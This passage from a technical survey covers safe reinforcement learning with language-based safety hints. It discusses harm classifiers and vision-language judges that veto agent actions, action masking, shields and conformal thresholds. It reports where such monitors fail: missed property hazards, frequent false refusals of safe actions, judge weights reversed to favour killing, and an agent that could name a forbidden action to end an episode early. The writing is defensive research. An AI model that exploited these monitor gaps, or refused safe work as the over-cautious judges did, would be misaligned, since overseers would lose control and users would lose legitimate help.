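| From another episode | 15 | 21.0% |

The constant did about as well as the real confidence. The 1.6-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.71), while the constant's advantage over no image scores probably was not (p = 0.036). The improvement is therefore not evidence that κ recognises danger. There were signs of this in September's measurements, where the median κ on the hard setting was already between 0.90 and 0.98, which left little room for it to differ between images.

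The experiment was too small to show that the two are equivalent. It could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more, which is larger than the constant's 10.6-point advantage over using no image scores. It also covered only one driving setting and one learning algorithm.

The control may not remove the image from training either. In September's formula, the bonus is κ multiplied by the safe-caption score, which also comes from the current image, so fixing κ alone would leave that score in place. If the safe score, like κ, hardly varies, the agent effectively receives a flat bonus at every step. Where an episode ends on arrival, a flat bonus would favour slow driving, which could explain the agents that hardly moved. Training another group on a completely fixed bonus would show whether the images contribute anything.

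## Asking a language model to judge each action

Tetteh and Fleming's tests show that a sentence about danger can match an image for reasons unrelated to danger. A more direct method is to give a model the proposed action, usually with a description of the situation, and ask whether the action is harmful. The model can be a small classifier trained on labelled examples or a large language model that answers in words. A system can use the verdict, like a similarity match, to block an action, lower its score or add a cost. SMALL already adds a cost based on its yes-or-no check.

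### A penalty for harmful commands

Early work on such judges used text adventures, many of which reward theft and violence or do not penalize them. In *Moral Scenarios for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) annotated 15 Infocom games. Annotators read the source code, about 16,000 lines per game, and marked events that were good or bad for the player or for others. Killing a person has a severity score of 3, theft 2 and trespassing 1. The agents never saw these labels, which were used only to measure their behaviour.

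The judge was RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers had further trained to tell acceptable from wrong conduct in short descriptions of everyday life. The system turns a command into a sentence such as "You take eyepatch." and the classifier returns the probability that it describes something immoral. If this harm score $f(a)$ exceeds a threshold $T$, the system subtracts a penalty $w$ from the action's value:

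$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - w\cdot\mathbf{1}[f(a) > T]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the kitchen agent values "put towel on stove" at 3 and "open drawer" at 2, and only the first has a harm score above the threshold. A penalty of 10 lowers the value of "put towel on stove" to −7, so the agent opens the drawer. A penalty of 0.5 lowers it only to 2.5, so the agent still puts the towel on the stove. If the classifier flags every command, they all lose the same amount and keep the same order, so the agent can still act but the penalty gives no protection.

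With a threshold of 50%, raising the penalty from 0 to 20 reduced harm per episode by 22%, from 0.89 to 0.70. It also reduced the agents' average score by 18%, from 2.34% of the maximum to 1.93%, so much of the reduction in harm may have come from agents doing less.

A larger study, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021), gave a better result. The researchers spent six months annotating 25 games with more than 400,000 lines of code, and found that 17.2% of the rewarded actions in expert walkthroughs were immoral. They started agents at five different points in each game, so that they saw more than the opening scenes, and set the penalty to 10. The table compares this method with several alternatives. Harm is the total severity of the agent's harmful actions in an episode.

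| Agent | Harm per episode | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Reward only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, penalty above threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Classifier, penalty proportional to harm score | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Classifier, deduction from reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| True labels, penalty | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| True labels, deduction from reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The thresholded penalty cut harm by 39% with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text gives a reduction of 64% and an improvement in 23 games, but its results show 39% and 22 games. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half the average reduction.

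When true labels replaced the classifier, the same penalty nearly eliminated harm, so most of the harm that remained with the classifier came from its mistakes. The classifier answered only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly. A penalty proportional to the harm score worked less well because small, unreliable scores on harmless commands also changed the agent's choices. Deducting 0.5 from the reward after each harmful action was also less effective because the agent had to cause harm before it could learn from it, though this method lets the judge consider the action's outcome.

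The classifier was given only the command, but "take lantern" may be theft in one room and harmless in another. In the workshop paper, Hendrycks and colleagues tried adding the preceding description of the scene. A harmful action scored higher than a harmless one 71.5% of the time with the command alone, but only 61.9% of the time with the description added, where chance is 50%. The classifier was trained on short statements about conduct, so long passages of game prose probably made its scores less accurate.

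### Adjusting choices after training

The penalty shapes an agent while it learns. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, instead adjusted the choices of agents that had already learned to maximise reward. They used ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games with labels for harms such as killing, stealing and deception. For each kind of harm, they trained a classifier on other games in the collection. The system converts its scores into probabilities that favour the less harmful actions, then mixes these with the agent's own:

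$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{game}}(a) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{judge}}(a)$$

The weight α can be changed at any time without retraining. But mixing does not block any action. If the agent assigns a probability of 90% to killing a guard and the judge assigns 5%, the mixture at α = 0.5 still assigns 47.5%.

The table shows violations relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100. Each mixed agent is steered away from one kind of harm. The column for all violations averages over these agents, and the last column is for the agent steered away from killing.

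| Agent | Points (% of maximum) | All violations | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward only | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 |
| Mixed, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 104 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 |
| Judge alone, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 |
| Choice by true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 30 |

The results only partly support Mujtaba and colleagues' conclusion that their method outperforms the older penalty. The method produces fewer violations at high values of α, but the agent also earns far fewer points. With α = 0.2, the mixed agents committed as many violations as the agent trained with the penalty and earned 30% fewer points. At α = 1, the judge makes every choice and the agent scores no better than random play. Mixing makes more sense when nobody can retrain the agent, or when one kind of harm matters much more than the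 others. For example, the judge alone halved killing compared with random play.

The classifiers caught 89.6% of harmful actions on average but raised many false alarms. For killing, the reported scores imply that only about 11% of flags were correct. The researchers accept this because a false alarm is less dangerous than a miss in these games, but the false alarms may have contributed to the lost points.

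Anyone who can set the weights can also reverse the effect. When Mujtaba and colleagues made the classifiers favour harmful actions, an agent that had learned restraint through the penalty reached a killing score of 163 at α = 0.8, about the same as that of the agent trained only for reward.

### The same movement in a safe and a dangerous scene

Whether an action is harmful often depends on the objects involved. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs simulated scenes in which a robot makes nearly the same movement but only one version is dangerous, such as placing a power bank on a tray or on a hob. The pairs help to distinguish caution from lack of skill, because a robot that fails to push a fork into a socket may just be bad at inserting things.

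Chen and colleagues trained four robot-control networks on the safe versions of ten tasks. As the robots improved at the safe versions, they also improved at the dangerous ones. The strongest network completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. In 61% of the dangerous attempts, it reached the point just before harm, such as holding a fork at a socket, so most of its failures were not refusals.

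The researchers then added the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B as a judge. It receives the instruction, a camera image and a label for the planned movement, such as "insert". It returns a risk score, a decision to allow or refuse the movement, and a brief reason. If the movement is refused, the robot holds still.

| Kind of hazard | Dangerous versions caught | Safe versions stopped |
|---|---|---|
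| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Injury to people | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The judge missed every property hazard. When the instruction was to throw away valuables, it gave a risk score of 0.1 and allowed the action. The prompt's only criterion is whether the next step "could cause harm", and the model apparently did not classify losing a ring as harm. An explicit rule against discarding valuables might fix this, so even a judge with broad general knowledge can benefit from a safety hint.

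Most of the useful information came from the instruction's wording. With text alone, the judge caught 92% of the dangerous versions and stopped 25% of the safe ones. Adding the image lowered these figures to 83% and 14%. With the image alone, the judge caught only 24% of the dangerous versions.

Even a false-alarm rate of 14% is a problem when danger is rare. If 10 of every 1,000 planned actions are dangerous, a judge with the combined text and image figures would catch about 8 of them and stop 137 safe ones, so only 6% of its refusals would be correct.

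Chen and colleagues also trained the robots to refuse, by mixing safe demonstrations with an equal number in which the robot approaches a dangerous task and then withdraws. The strongest network's completion rate fell from 33% to 4% on dangerous tasks and stayed at 36% on safe ones. On a real robot arm, with harmless props, dangerous completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%. The remaining failures in simulation mostly involved pairs of safe and dangerous tasks that look alike or have similar instructions, such as handing a baby a safe or an unsafe object. A robot trained this way doesn't have to wait for a judge, but it may need new demonstrations to handle a new kind of hazard.

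### Recognising a hazard without removing it

A judge that only vetoes actions cannot deal with a danger that already exists, such as a lit stove that someone has to turn off. In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether eleven models that accept both text and images act on the hazards they recognise. They placed six kinds of hazard, including unattended stoves and phones left in sinks, in 30 simulated kitchens.

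In one test, a model looked at a scene and reported any hazard. In the other, the same model chose the next action for an agent doing a household task. It succeeded only if it chose the action that corrects the hazard and stated that the action was meant to remove a hazard. The researchers supplied the correct history of earlier actions at every step, so a model's earlier mistakes could not cause it to fail. The table gives average success rates when the models also received a text description of the visible objects. For the last column, a separate copy of the model first judged the scene and passed its findings to the copy that acted.

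| Model | Recognised hazard | Corrected hazard | Corrected with separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | 60.1% | – |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 60.8% | 12.3% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 57.2% | 19.7% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.0% | 7.0% | 25.1% |

The Gemini figures come from only 100 examples. With images alone, Gemini recognised 52.5% of hazards and corrected 33.1%. All these models predate the best ones available in late 2026, so the gap may have changed.

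In steps without a hazard, Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected action 80.7% of the time, so a general inability to plan does not explain the gap. Most of the wrong choices advanced the household task, which suggests that the models prioritized it. The scoring is also strict, since a model that turned off the stove but gave a different purpose would fail.

The separate judge in effect writes a safety hint for the agent. These hints improved average performance for eight of the nine models that Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tested this way, but the effect varied greatly. For Qwen 3 VL 32B, the success rate on misused appliances rose from 0.7% to 71.1%. Its success rate on fire hazards fell from 71.2% to 43.7%, although the same model had recognised 99.5% of them as a judge. A correct hint therefore does not guarantee the right action, even when a language model reads it and no similarity matching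 is involved.

Nearly all the models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had placed none. The judge in HazardArena had a much lower false-alarm rate of 14%, perhaps because it had to decide only whether a particular next step was harmful, while these models were asked to look for any hazards.

### Checking advice in a simulator

If a reliable simulator exists, a system can test a language model's advice before using it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* for an agent that controls a simulated power grid. The agent changes how lines connect to substations to prevent line overloads and keep voltages within limits.

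The agent stores its experience and learns from it repeatedly. Every 200 training steps, the system selects stored actions with rewards below 0.3. For each one, it gives the language model a description of the overloaded lines, the abnormal voltages and the action that worked badly. The model proposes a different change in a fixed format, such as moving line 93 to connection point 1. A program rejects invalid proposals, and the simulator calculates what the others would do. The system then stores the new action, with the resulting reward and cost, next to the original.

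Bad advice from the language model does not corrupt the agent's experience, because the simulator supplies the consequences of each action. The system's weak point is that it selects actions for review by low reward, so it overlooks dangerous actions that earn a good reward.

The agents also had a separate safety cost, as in a CMDP. The table gives results on the larger of two grids. The second and third agents receive suggestions from a language model, but without the safety-focused review.

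| Agent | Steps before collapse | Line overloads | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 92 | 1.03% | 4.34% |
| Language model suggestions | 190 | 0.85% | 6.79% |
| Suggestions and safety cost | 271 | 0.49% | 3.11% |
| Safety cost and safety-focused review | 357 | 0.42% | 1.73% |

The review most clearly reduced voltage violations, which fell by 44% compared with the third agent. On the smaller grid, a simple physics-based rule tried a few plausible corrections in the simulator and kept the best. It did better on overloads than the full method (0.45% against 0.82%), but its agent kept the grid running only half as long. This suggests that much of the safety benefit can come from the simulator, with the language model mainly proposing corrections to try.

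The system uses the language model only during training, so the model adds no delay when the trained agent acts, but it also cannot catch new mistakes. Training took about 35 hours instead of 5, and the memory requirement rose from 16 to as much as 80 gigabytes.

### Writing the allowed actions into the prompt

When the agent itself is a language model, a designer can state the permitted actions in its prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, call this verbalised action masking. The prompt describes the situation and lists the allowed actions, and the model must reply with one of them in a fixed format. A program then checks whether the reply is on the list. In training, the reward for action $a$ with list $M$ is

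$$\tilde r(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } a \in M \\ -p & \text{otherwise, and the episode ends}\end{cases}$$

where $p$ is a fixed penalty.

An ordinary action mask sets a forbidden action's probability to zero. Listing the allowed actions in a prompt does not, because the model can still write anything. The program enforces the list by checking whether the reply exactly matches an entry, so it needs no similarity threshold. In the kitchen game, if the list contains "turn off stove" and "open drawer" but the model replies "put towel on stove", the program can refuse to pass the command to the game.

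The penalty alone is weaker. If $p$ is 1 and the agent expects to lose 3 points by continuing, it does better by naming a forbidden action and ending the episode. A designer who uses the method for safety should therefore keep the program's check in place after training.

Zhang and colleagues developed the method to make a chess-playing model explore more moves, and did not test it for safety. If none of the model's sampled moves is the best one, the system removes them from the list and prompts the model again, so it can't keep choosing the same moves. On 10,000 chess puzzles it had not trained on, a three-billion-parameter model trained with this method did better than a seven-billion-parameter model trained without it.

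Chess suits the method because a program can list every legal move and an engine can rate each one. Text games often supply a list of valid commands too, but they don't rate how safe each command is. Someone has to decide which commands to leave off the list, either by hand or by using semantic similarity, a language model judge or a shield built from a formal model. The program's check then enforces that decision exactly, even where it is wrong.

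### How judging compares with similarity

In an early comparison, Lou and colleagues got better results with semantic similarity than by asking a language model directly. More recent studies have rarely tested both methods on the same task, so comparing them means combining results from different settings.

In principle, a judge has a clear advantage in handling negation because it reads the rule and the action together and can connect "not" with "open the valve". But in the robot tests by Jin and colleagues, a language model that gave a direct verdict let through most commands containing a prohibition. HazardArena and SafetyALFRED don't test negation, because their judges look for harm in general and do not apply negated rules.

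A judge can also consider the instruction, the image and the agent's earlier actions together, and HazardArena shows that this lets it distinguish many scenes that require the same movement. But adding context to the prompt can help or hurt. In SafetyALFRED, a longer prompt with the agent's available actions and a worked example lowered the recognition rate of Qwen 2.5 VL 72B from 60.8% to 44.4% when the model already had a text description of the scene. With images alone, the longer prompt raised the rate of Qwen 3 VL 32B from 35.1% to 49.2%.

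Computing similarity is much faster than asking a language model for a verdict. The sentence encoder of Reimers and Gurevych took about half a millisecond per sentence, while Chen and colleagues measured 1.2 to 3.0 seconds per verdict, depending on the size of the model. At three seconds each, judging every action in a million-step training run would take 35 days. Chen and colleagues therefore query the model once at the start and then about every 20 steps, and reuse the latest verdict in between. This would cut the time to less than two days, but a verdict can be out of date by the time the robot acts. A small classifier like those in the text games is a compromise, since it judges harm directly without generating a written answer.

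A system could also use similarity to select the commands closest to a hint and send only those to the judge. This would eliminate most of the time spent on judging and remove many false alarms. However, the judge would never see a dangerous command that the encoder missed.

None of these studies gives a price per verdict. The closest evidence is that training time rose sevenfold for the power grid, and that Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on only 100 examples because of its cost. An encoder takes little time and money by comparison.

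A fixed encoder gives the same text practically the same vector each time, but a language model may answer the same question differently because its output is normally sampled partly at random. Both HazardArena and SafetyALFRED turned this randomness off, but neither measured how often a repeated question received the same verdict. The prompt's wording probably matters more, given how much a longer prompt changed recognition rates in SafetyALFRED. A designer who rewrites the prompt therefore needs to measure the judge's misses and false alarms again.

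## What can be guaranteed when the matching makes mistakes

Trained networks, similarity thresholds and language model judges all miss some dangers. A designer can still guarantee something about an agent that relies on one of them, but has to specify whether the guarantee covers every action, most episodes or only the average, and whether it applies to the hint as written or to a formal rule derived from it.

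### Three kinds of promise

The strictest promise is that the agent never does anything unsafe. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers problems of this kind, in which the agent must respect a safety limit at every step, even while learning. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version for total cost, which must stay within a limit ξ with probability 1:

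$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t \le \xi\Big] = 1$$

A weaker promise limits the chance that anything goes wrong during an episode. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[s_t \text{ is safe at every step } t\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

With δ = 0.05, the agent may enter an unsafe state in up to 5% of episodes. A CMDP gives a weaker guarantee because it limits the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a limit does not ensure a low cost in every episode.

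A very small cost budget limits the chance of a violation. Every episode with a violation has a cost of at least 1, so an average cost of 0.05 means that at most 5% of episodes contain one. A budget of 1 or more gives no such limit. Conversely, a 5% limit on the chance of a violation does not limit how many violations a single episode can contain. Mestres and colleagues also note that a suitable cost constraint can imply the probability limit, but that the two are not equivalent.

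Some proofs give a guarantee that holds only with a certain probability, which is easy to confuse with the probability that an episode is safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that average cost stays within budget throughout learning with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With δ = 0.005, a designer can be 99% confident that the average stays within budget, but fewer than 99% of episodes may be safe.

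Mestres and colleagues also try to limit violations during training, which common methods for CMDPs generally don't guarantee. Among the policy updates that should keep the constraint satisfied, their method looks for the one closest to the update that would most improve reward. They prove that, with high probability, an agent that starts out safe exceeds its limit by no more than a margin that depends on the bias in the cost estimates and on a sampling error, which shrinks as the agent collects more episodes. The chance of failure grows with the number of updates. If each update has a 0.1% chance of breaking the guarantee, the probability that it holds for 100 updates is at least 90%. They used the method to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that these implementations do not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

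### How a shield is computed

A shield can give the two stronger guarantees because it works from a model of the environment and does not have to learn from violations. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software that computes a shield from three inputs: a model that lists the states, the actions and the probability of each outcome; a formal rule, such as "the agent never enters lava"; and a risk threshold δ.

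For each action $a$ in each state $s$, the software calculates the probability that the agent will eventually break the rule:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s')$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy can achieve from $s'$. The shield permits an action if its risk is no greater than δ. The table shows an invented example for an agent standing on a slippery ledge.

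| Action | Chance of slipping into lava now | Lowest later risk otherwise | Total risk | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk along the edge | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.118 | blocked | blocked |
| cross the bridge | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.021 | blocked | permitted |
| step back | 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 | permitted | permitted |

For the edge, the calculation is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.020 = 0.118. The software does this once, before training, and stores the results.

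A pre-shield gives the agent the permitted actions as an action mask. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces a choice that is too risky. The post-shield works with any learning algorithm but can bias what the agent learns, because the result of a replaced action doesn't come from the action the agent chose. If every action exceeds the risk threshold, the pre-shield permits the least risky ones, so an agent that starts in a bad position can still come to harm.

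With δ = 0, the shield guarantees that the agent never breaks the rule if the model is correct and the agent starts in a state with a risk-free action. A risk-free action can lead only to states from which some policy is certain to stay safe, so the agent always has another risk-free action.

With a positive threshold δ, the risk over a whole episode can exceed δ. The calculation assumes the agent will behave as safely as possible after the current action, but the agent may take another small risk at the next step. Suppose it walks beside the lava for 50 steps, with a 1% chance of slipping in at each step, and could leave safely at any time. A shield with δ = 0.01 would permit every step, yet the chance of falling in at some point is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

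Pranger and Könighofer tested shields in MiniGridSafe, a set of grid games with slippery floors and moving opponents. In one game, the agent had to reach a goal near lava and had a 10% chance of slipping sideways on certain tiles. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training.

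In another game, the agent had to avoid an opponent, and the shield used δ = 0. The shield's model had the opponent always make the most dangerous move, so the guarantee did not depend on predicting the opponent correctly. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding capture, while the unshielded agent earned little reward and was repeatedly caught. Each result is an average over five training runs.

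These games suit shields well because the software generates the model directly from the game, so the two match. For a real kitchen, someone would have to write the model and a function that converts sensor readings into the model's states. The software also has to list every state, which restricts it to small problems.

### From the sentence to the formal rule

A shield's guarantee covers the formal rule, even if the rule doesn't express what the person meant. Suppose the hint is "keep the towel away from the stove", but the formal rule counts a state as unsafe only if the towel touches the stove. The agent may then leave the towel one centimetre from the burner. The shield would correctly calculate zero risk under that rule, so checking the shield would not reveal the problem.

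Language models can now write such rules. Yao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a game where an agent delivers coffee and mail around an office. A person writes "We need to be careful not to bump into any plants and printers", and a language model extracts the forbidden objects, "plant" and "printer". The system converts these into conditions it can check in the game. If the agent's new state meets one, a monitor applies a penalty and ends the episode.

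In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game, the researchers added a stone and the rule "Do not touch the stone". The agent had to break the rule to learn it. Violations accumulated rapidly for the first 0.7 million training samples and had stopped by about 1.5 million. An exact, machine-readable rule therefore does not prevent violations by itself. To block a step before the agent touches the stone, the system would also need to predict where the step leads.

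If the language model leaves "printer" off the list, the monitor records nothing when the agent hits a printer. The list also can't express sequential rules such as "do not walk on water after walking on grass", because the monitor checks only the current state.

In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model writes the whole cost function from descriptions of the task and the cost. The researchers acknowledge that the function may be unreliable, so they measure how conservative it is and accept it only if the measurement is within a preset range. This check can reject a function that flags almost everything or almost nothing, but it could still accept one that confuses water with lava if the agent encounters both about equally often.

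Even a correct rule needs a correct description of the current state. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to produce this description from images or other raw data. In one of their tasks, the agent sees a picture of a Sudoku grid and must not repeat a number in a row or column. The network learns to identify the number in each cell from feedback on whether moves broke the rules. The system then masks every move that would be illegal under the most likely description of the grid.

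This greatly reduced violations across four tasks. The system also rules out impossible descriptions, such as two numbers in one cell, but a possible description can still be wrong. If the same method gave a 60% probability that a stove was off, it would treat the stove as off and permit the action involving the towel, despite a 40% chance that the stove is lit. A more cautious design would mask the action unless it was very likely to be safe, but this would cause more false alarms.

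### What a predicted cost can promise

Systems that learn from a predicted cost have no model from which to calculate risk, but simple arithmetic relates the predicted cost to the true one. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the agent truly violates the hint at step $t$, and let $\hat c_t$ be 1 if the matching step flags it. Let $m_t$ be 1 for a miss and $f_t$ be 1 for a false alarm. At every step,

$$c_t = \hat c_t + m_t - f_t$$

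Adding up the steps and averaging over episodes under policy π gives

$$J_C(\pi) = J_{\hat C}(\pi) + M(\pi) - F(\pi) \;\le\; J_{\hat C}(\pi) + M(\pi)$$

where $J_C$ is the true cost per episode, $J_{\hat C}$ is the predicted cost, and $M$ and $F$ are the expected numbers of misses and false alarms. If training keeps the predicted cost within a budget $H$, the true cost is at most $H + M(\pi)$.

The bound is useful only if the designer knows $M(\pi)$, the number of misses under the agent's own policy. Recall measured on other data doesn't give this number, because recall is an average over whichever violations those data contain. In the invented example below, the matching flags every move onto water but misses every move into a pond.

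| | Water steps | Pond steps | Recall | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 98 | 2 | 98% | 98 | 100 |
| Trained agent, per episode | 1 | 20 | 5% | 1 | 21 |

Training can easily cause this shift. Suppose a shortcut through either water or a pond is worth 1 point, and the Lagrange multiplier is 4. The water shortcut then has a net value of −3, while the pond shortcut keeps its value of 1, so the agent learns to avoid water and cross ponds. Because the 20 misses don't appear in the training signal, the predicted cost is only 1, well below the budget of 5, and the multiplier falls.

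Mestres and colleagues' proof has the same gap. It allows for bias in the cost estimate, including bias from systematic misses, but the designer has to supply a limit on that bias that holds for every policy.

Even with a correct cost function, an agent can underestimate future costs. Many algorithms also train a network to predict these costs, and *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) attributes frequent violations during training to predictions that are too low.

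### How misses add up

Even without this shift, a high recall offers little protection over many decisions. Suppose an agent makes 50 hazardous choices, and a check with the 98% recall reported for Lou and colleagues' fine-tuned encoder catches each one independently. The chance that it misses at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

| Hazardous choices | Chance of at least one miss at 98% recall |
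|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

To bring the chance down to 5% over 50 choices, the check would need a recall of about 99.9%.

Real errors aren't independent. A fixed encoder that misreads "douse the burner" once will misread it every time. Suppose it always misses 2% of phrases and catches the rest, and each household uses only one phrase, 50 times. The average is still one miss per household, but 98% of households have none and 2% have 50. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance that a given household has any miss and greatly understates the number of misses in the worst-affected households.

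Repeating the same check doesn't help with this kind of error. A second check helps only to the extent that it fails on different phrases, which a designer has to measure. However the errors are related, the chance of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the individual chances. For 50 choices with a 2% chance of a miss each, that sum is 100%, so the limit is useless. At 0.1% each, the limit is 5%.

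### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets a designer choose the threshold so that the expected miss rate stays below a target. It compares a new case with labelled earlier cases and needs no assumptions about how good the encoder is. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to warning systems for drivers and robots.

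Suppose the target is a miss rate of at most 5%. The designer collects 99 examples of true violations and computes the similarity score of each. If the five lowest scores are 0.31, 0.36, 0.38, 0.41 and 0.43, the threshold is 0.43, and the system flags every situation that scores 0.43 or higher.

To see why this works, add one new violation to the 99. If it comes from the same source, it is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places in the ranking. The system misses it only if it scores below the fifth-lowest of the original examples, which puts it in one of the bottom five places. The chance of that is 5 in 100. In general, for $n$ examples and a target miss rate ε, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where

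$$k = \lfloor \varepsilon\,(n+1) \rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. With fewer than 19 examples and a 5% target, $k$ is zero, and the only way to guarantee the target is to flag everything.

The guarantee covers only misses. If the encoder gives violations and safe situations similar scores, the threshold will be low and the system will raise many false alarms. Still, Luo and colleagues reported false alarm rates below 1% in many of their setups, and most of their experiments used only about 50 unsafe examples.

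The 5% is also an average over possible sets of examples. An unlucky designer may draw 99 violations with unusually high scores and set the threshold too high. For about one set in 20, the true miss rate will exceed 9%. A larger set reduces this variation.

Conformal prediction does not make errors independent. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision. It could matter to a company with a large fleet, where many warnings might fail at once. In their driving data, failures were not strongly correlated.

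### A robot that asks for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction with a language model that plans a robot's actions. The model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the system keeps every option above a calibrated threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. In one scenario, the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one.

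The researchers calibrated the threshold on 400 scenarios, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label. The table shows their test results on real robots.

| Test | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, with help | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
| Sorting food, no help | – | 41% | 38% | never |
| Office kitchen, with help | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
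| Office kitchen, no help | – | 62% | 51% | never |

The robot met its target for choosing the right plan in both tests. In the kitchen it completed fewer tasks than the target, because the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plan. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the relevant objects correctly and that the person answers correctly. It still holds with a weaker model, but the person has to answer more requests. When the researchers used GPT-3.5 in a version without the physical robot, the success rate was again 87%, but the request rate rose to 86%.

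Sorting food takes several steps, and each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest score that the correct option receives at any step. A designer could adapt this to safety hints by collecting 99 episodes that contain violations and recording the lowest-scoring violation in each. Setting the threshold at the fifth-lowest of those scores would limit the chance of missing any violation in a new violating episode to 5%. This accounts for errors accumulating over an episode, but the threshold will usually be lower, and false alarms more frequent, than with calibration on single steps.

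### Why a changing policy breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument requires the old and new violations to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Training breaks this assumption. If the 99 examples come from an early agent that often walked into water, they are of little use for predicting the violations of a later agent that has learned to cross ponds. The later agent's violations tend to have low scores because training penalized the high-scoring ones. The true miss rate could then be far above 5%, even though the calculation was correct when the designer made it.

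Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with a similar problem for a car that must avoid a pedestrian. The car's driving affects how the pedestrian walks, so every change in the car's policy makes earlier observations less representative. After each round of driving, their system recalibrates the safety distance on new observations. It then adds a margin based on

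$$\max_t \|y_t(\pi') - y_t(\pi)\| \le \beta\,\|\pi' - \pi\|$$

where $y_t$ is the pedestrian's position, π and π′ are the old and new policies, and β limits how strongly the pedestrian can react. If β is 0.5 and the policy changes by 0.2 units, the pedestrian's path can shift by at most 0.1. The method kept its guarantee in simulations of a car and a quadcopter, but the designer has to know β.

Text commands have no comparable physical distance between them. A designer could instead limit how much the agent's action probabilities change. If an update moves at most 0.1% of the probability at each step, the chance of any particular kind of 50-step episode, including one with a miss, changes by at most 5 percentage points. One such update could therefore raise the chance of a miss by as much as the original 5% target.

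It is simpler to stop training, calibrate on violations by the finished agent, and recalibrate after any further training. This can take a long time when the agent is fairly safe. If it breaks the rule in one episode out of 100, collecting 99 violating episodes takes about 9,900 episodes, preferably in a simulator. Someone also has to find the violations without relying on the matching step. Otherwise the examples would leave out the violations that the matching step misses, and the threshold would be too high.

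### Whether misses or false alarms do more harm

Most experiments on noisy similarity signals concern rewards. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, trained agents to follow written instructions in three games and gave them extra reward when their behaviour had a high cosine similarity to the current instruction. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents received some of this reward for falling off cliffs. Similarity also remained high when the researchers negated the instruction, reversed the behaviour or put its parts in the wrong order.

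The table gives scores for one of the two similarity models tested. The curiosity reward is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations and uses no language.

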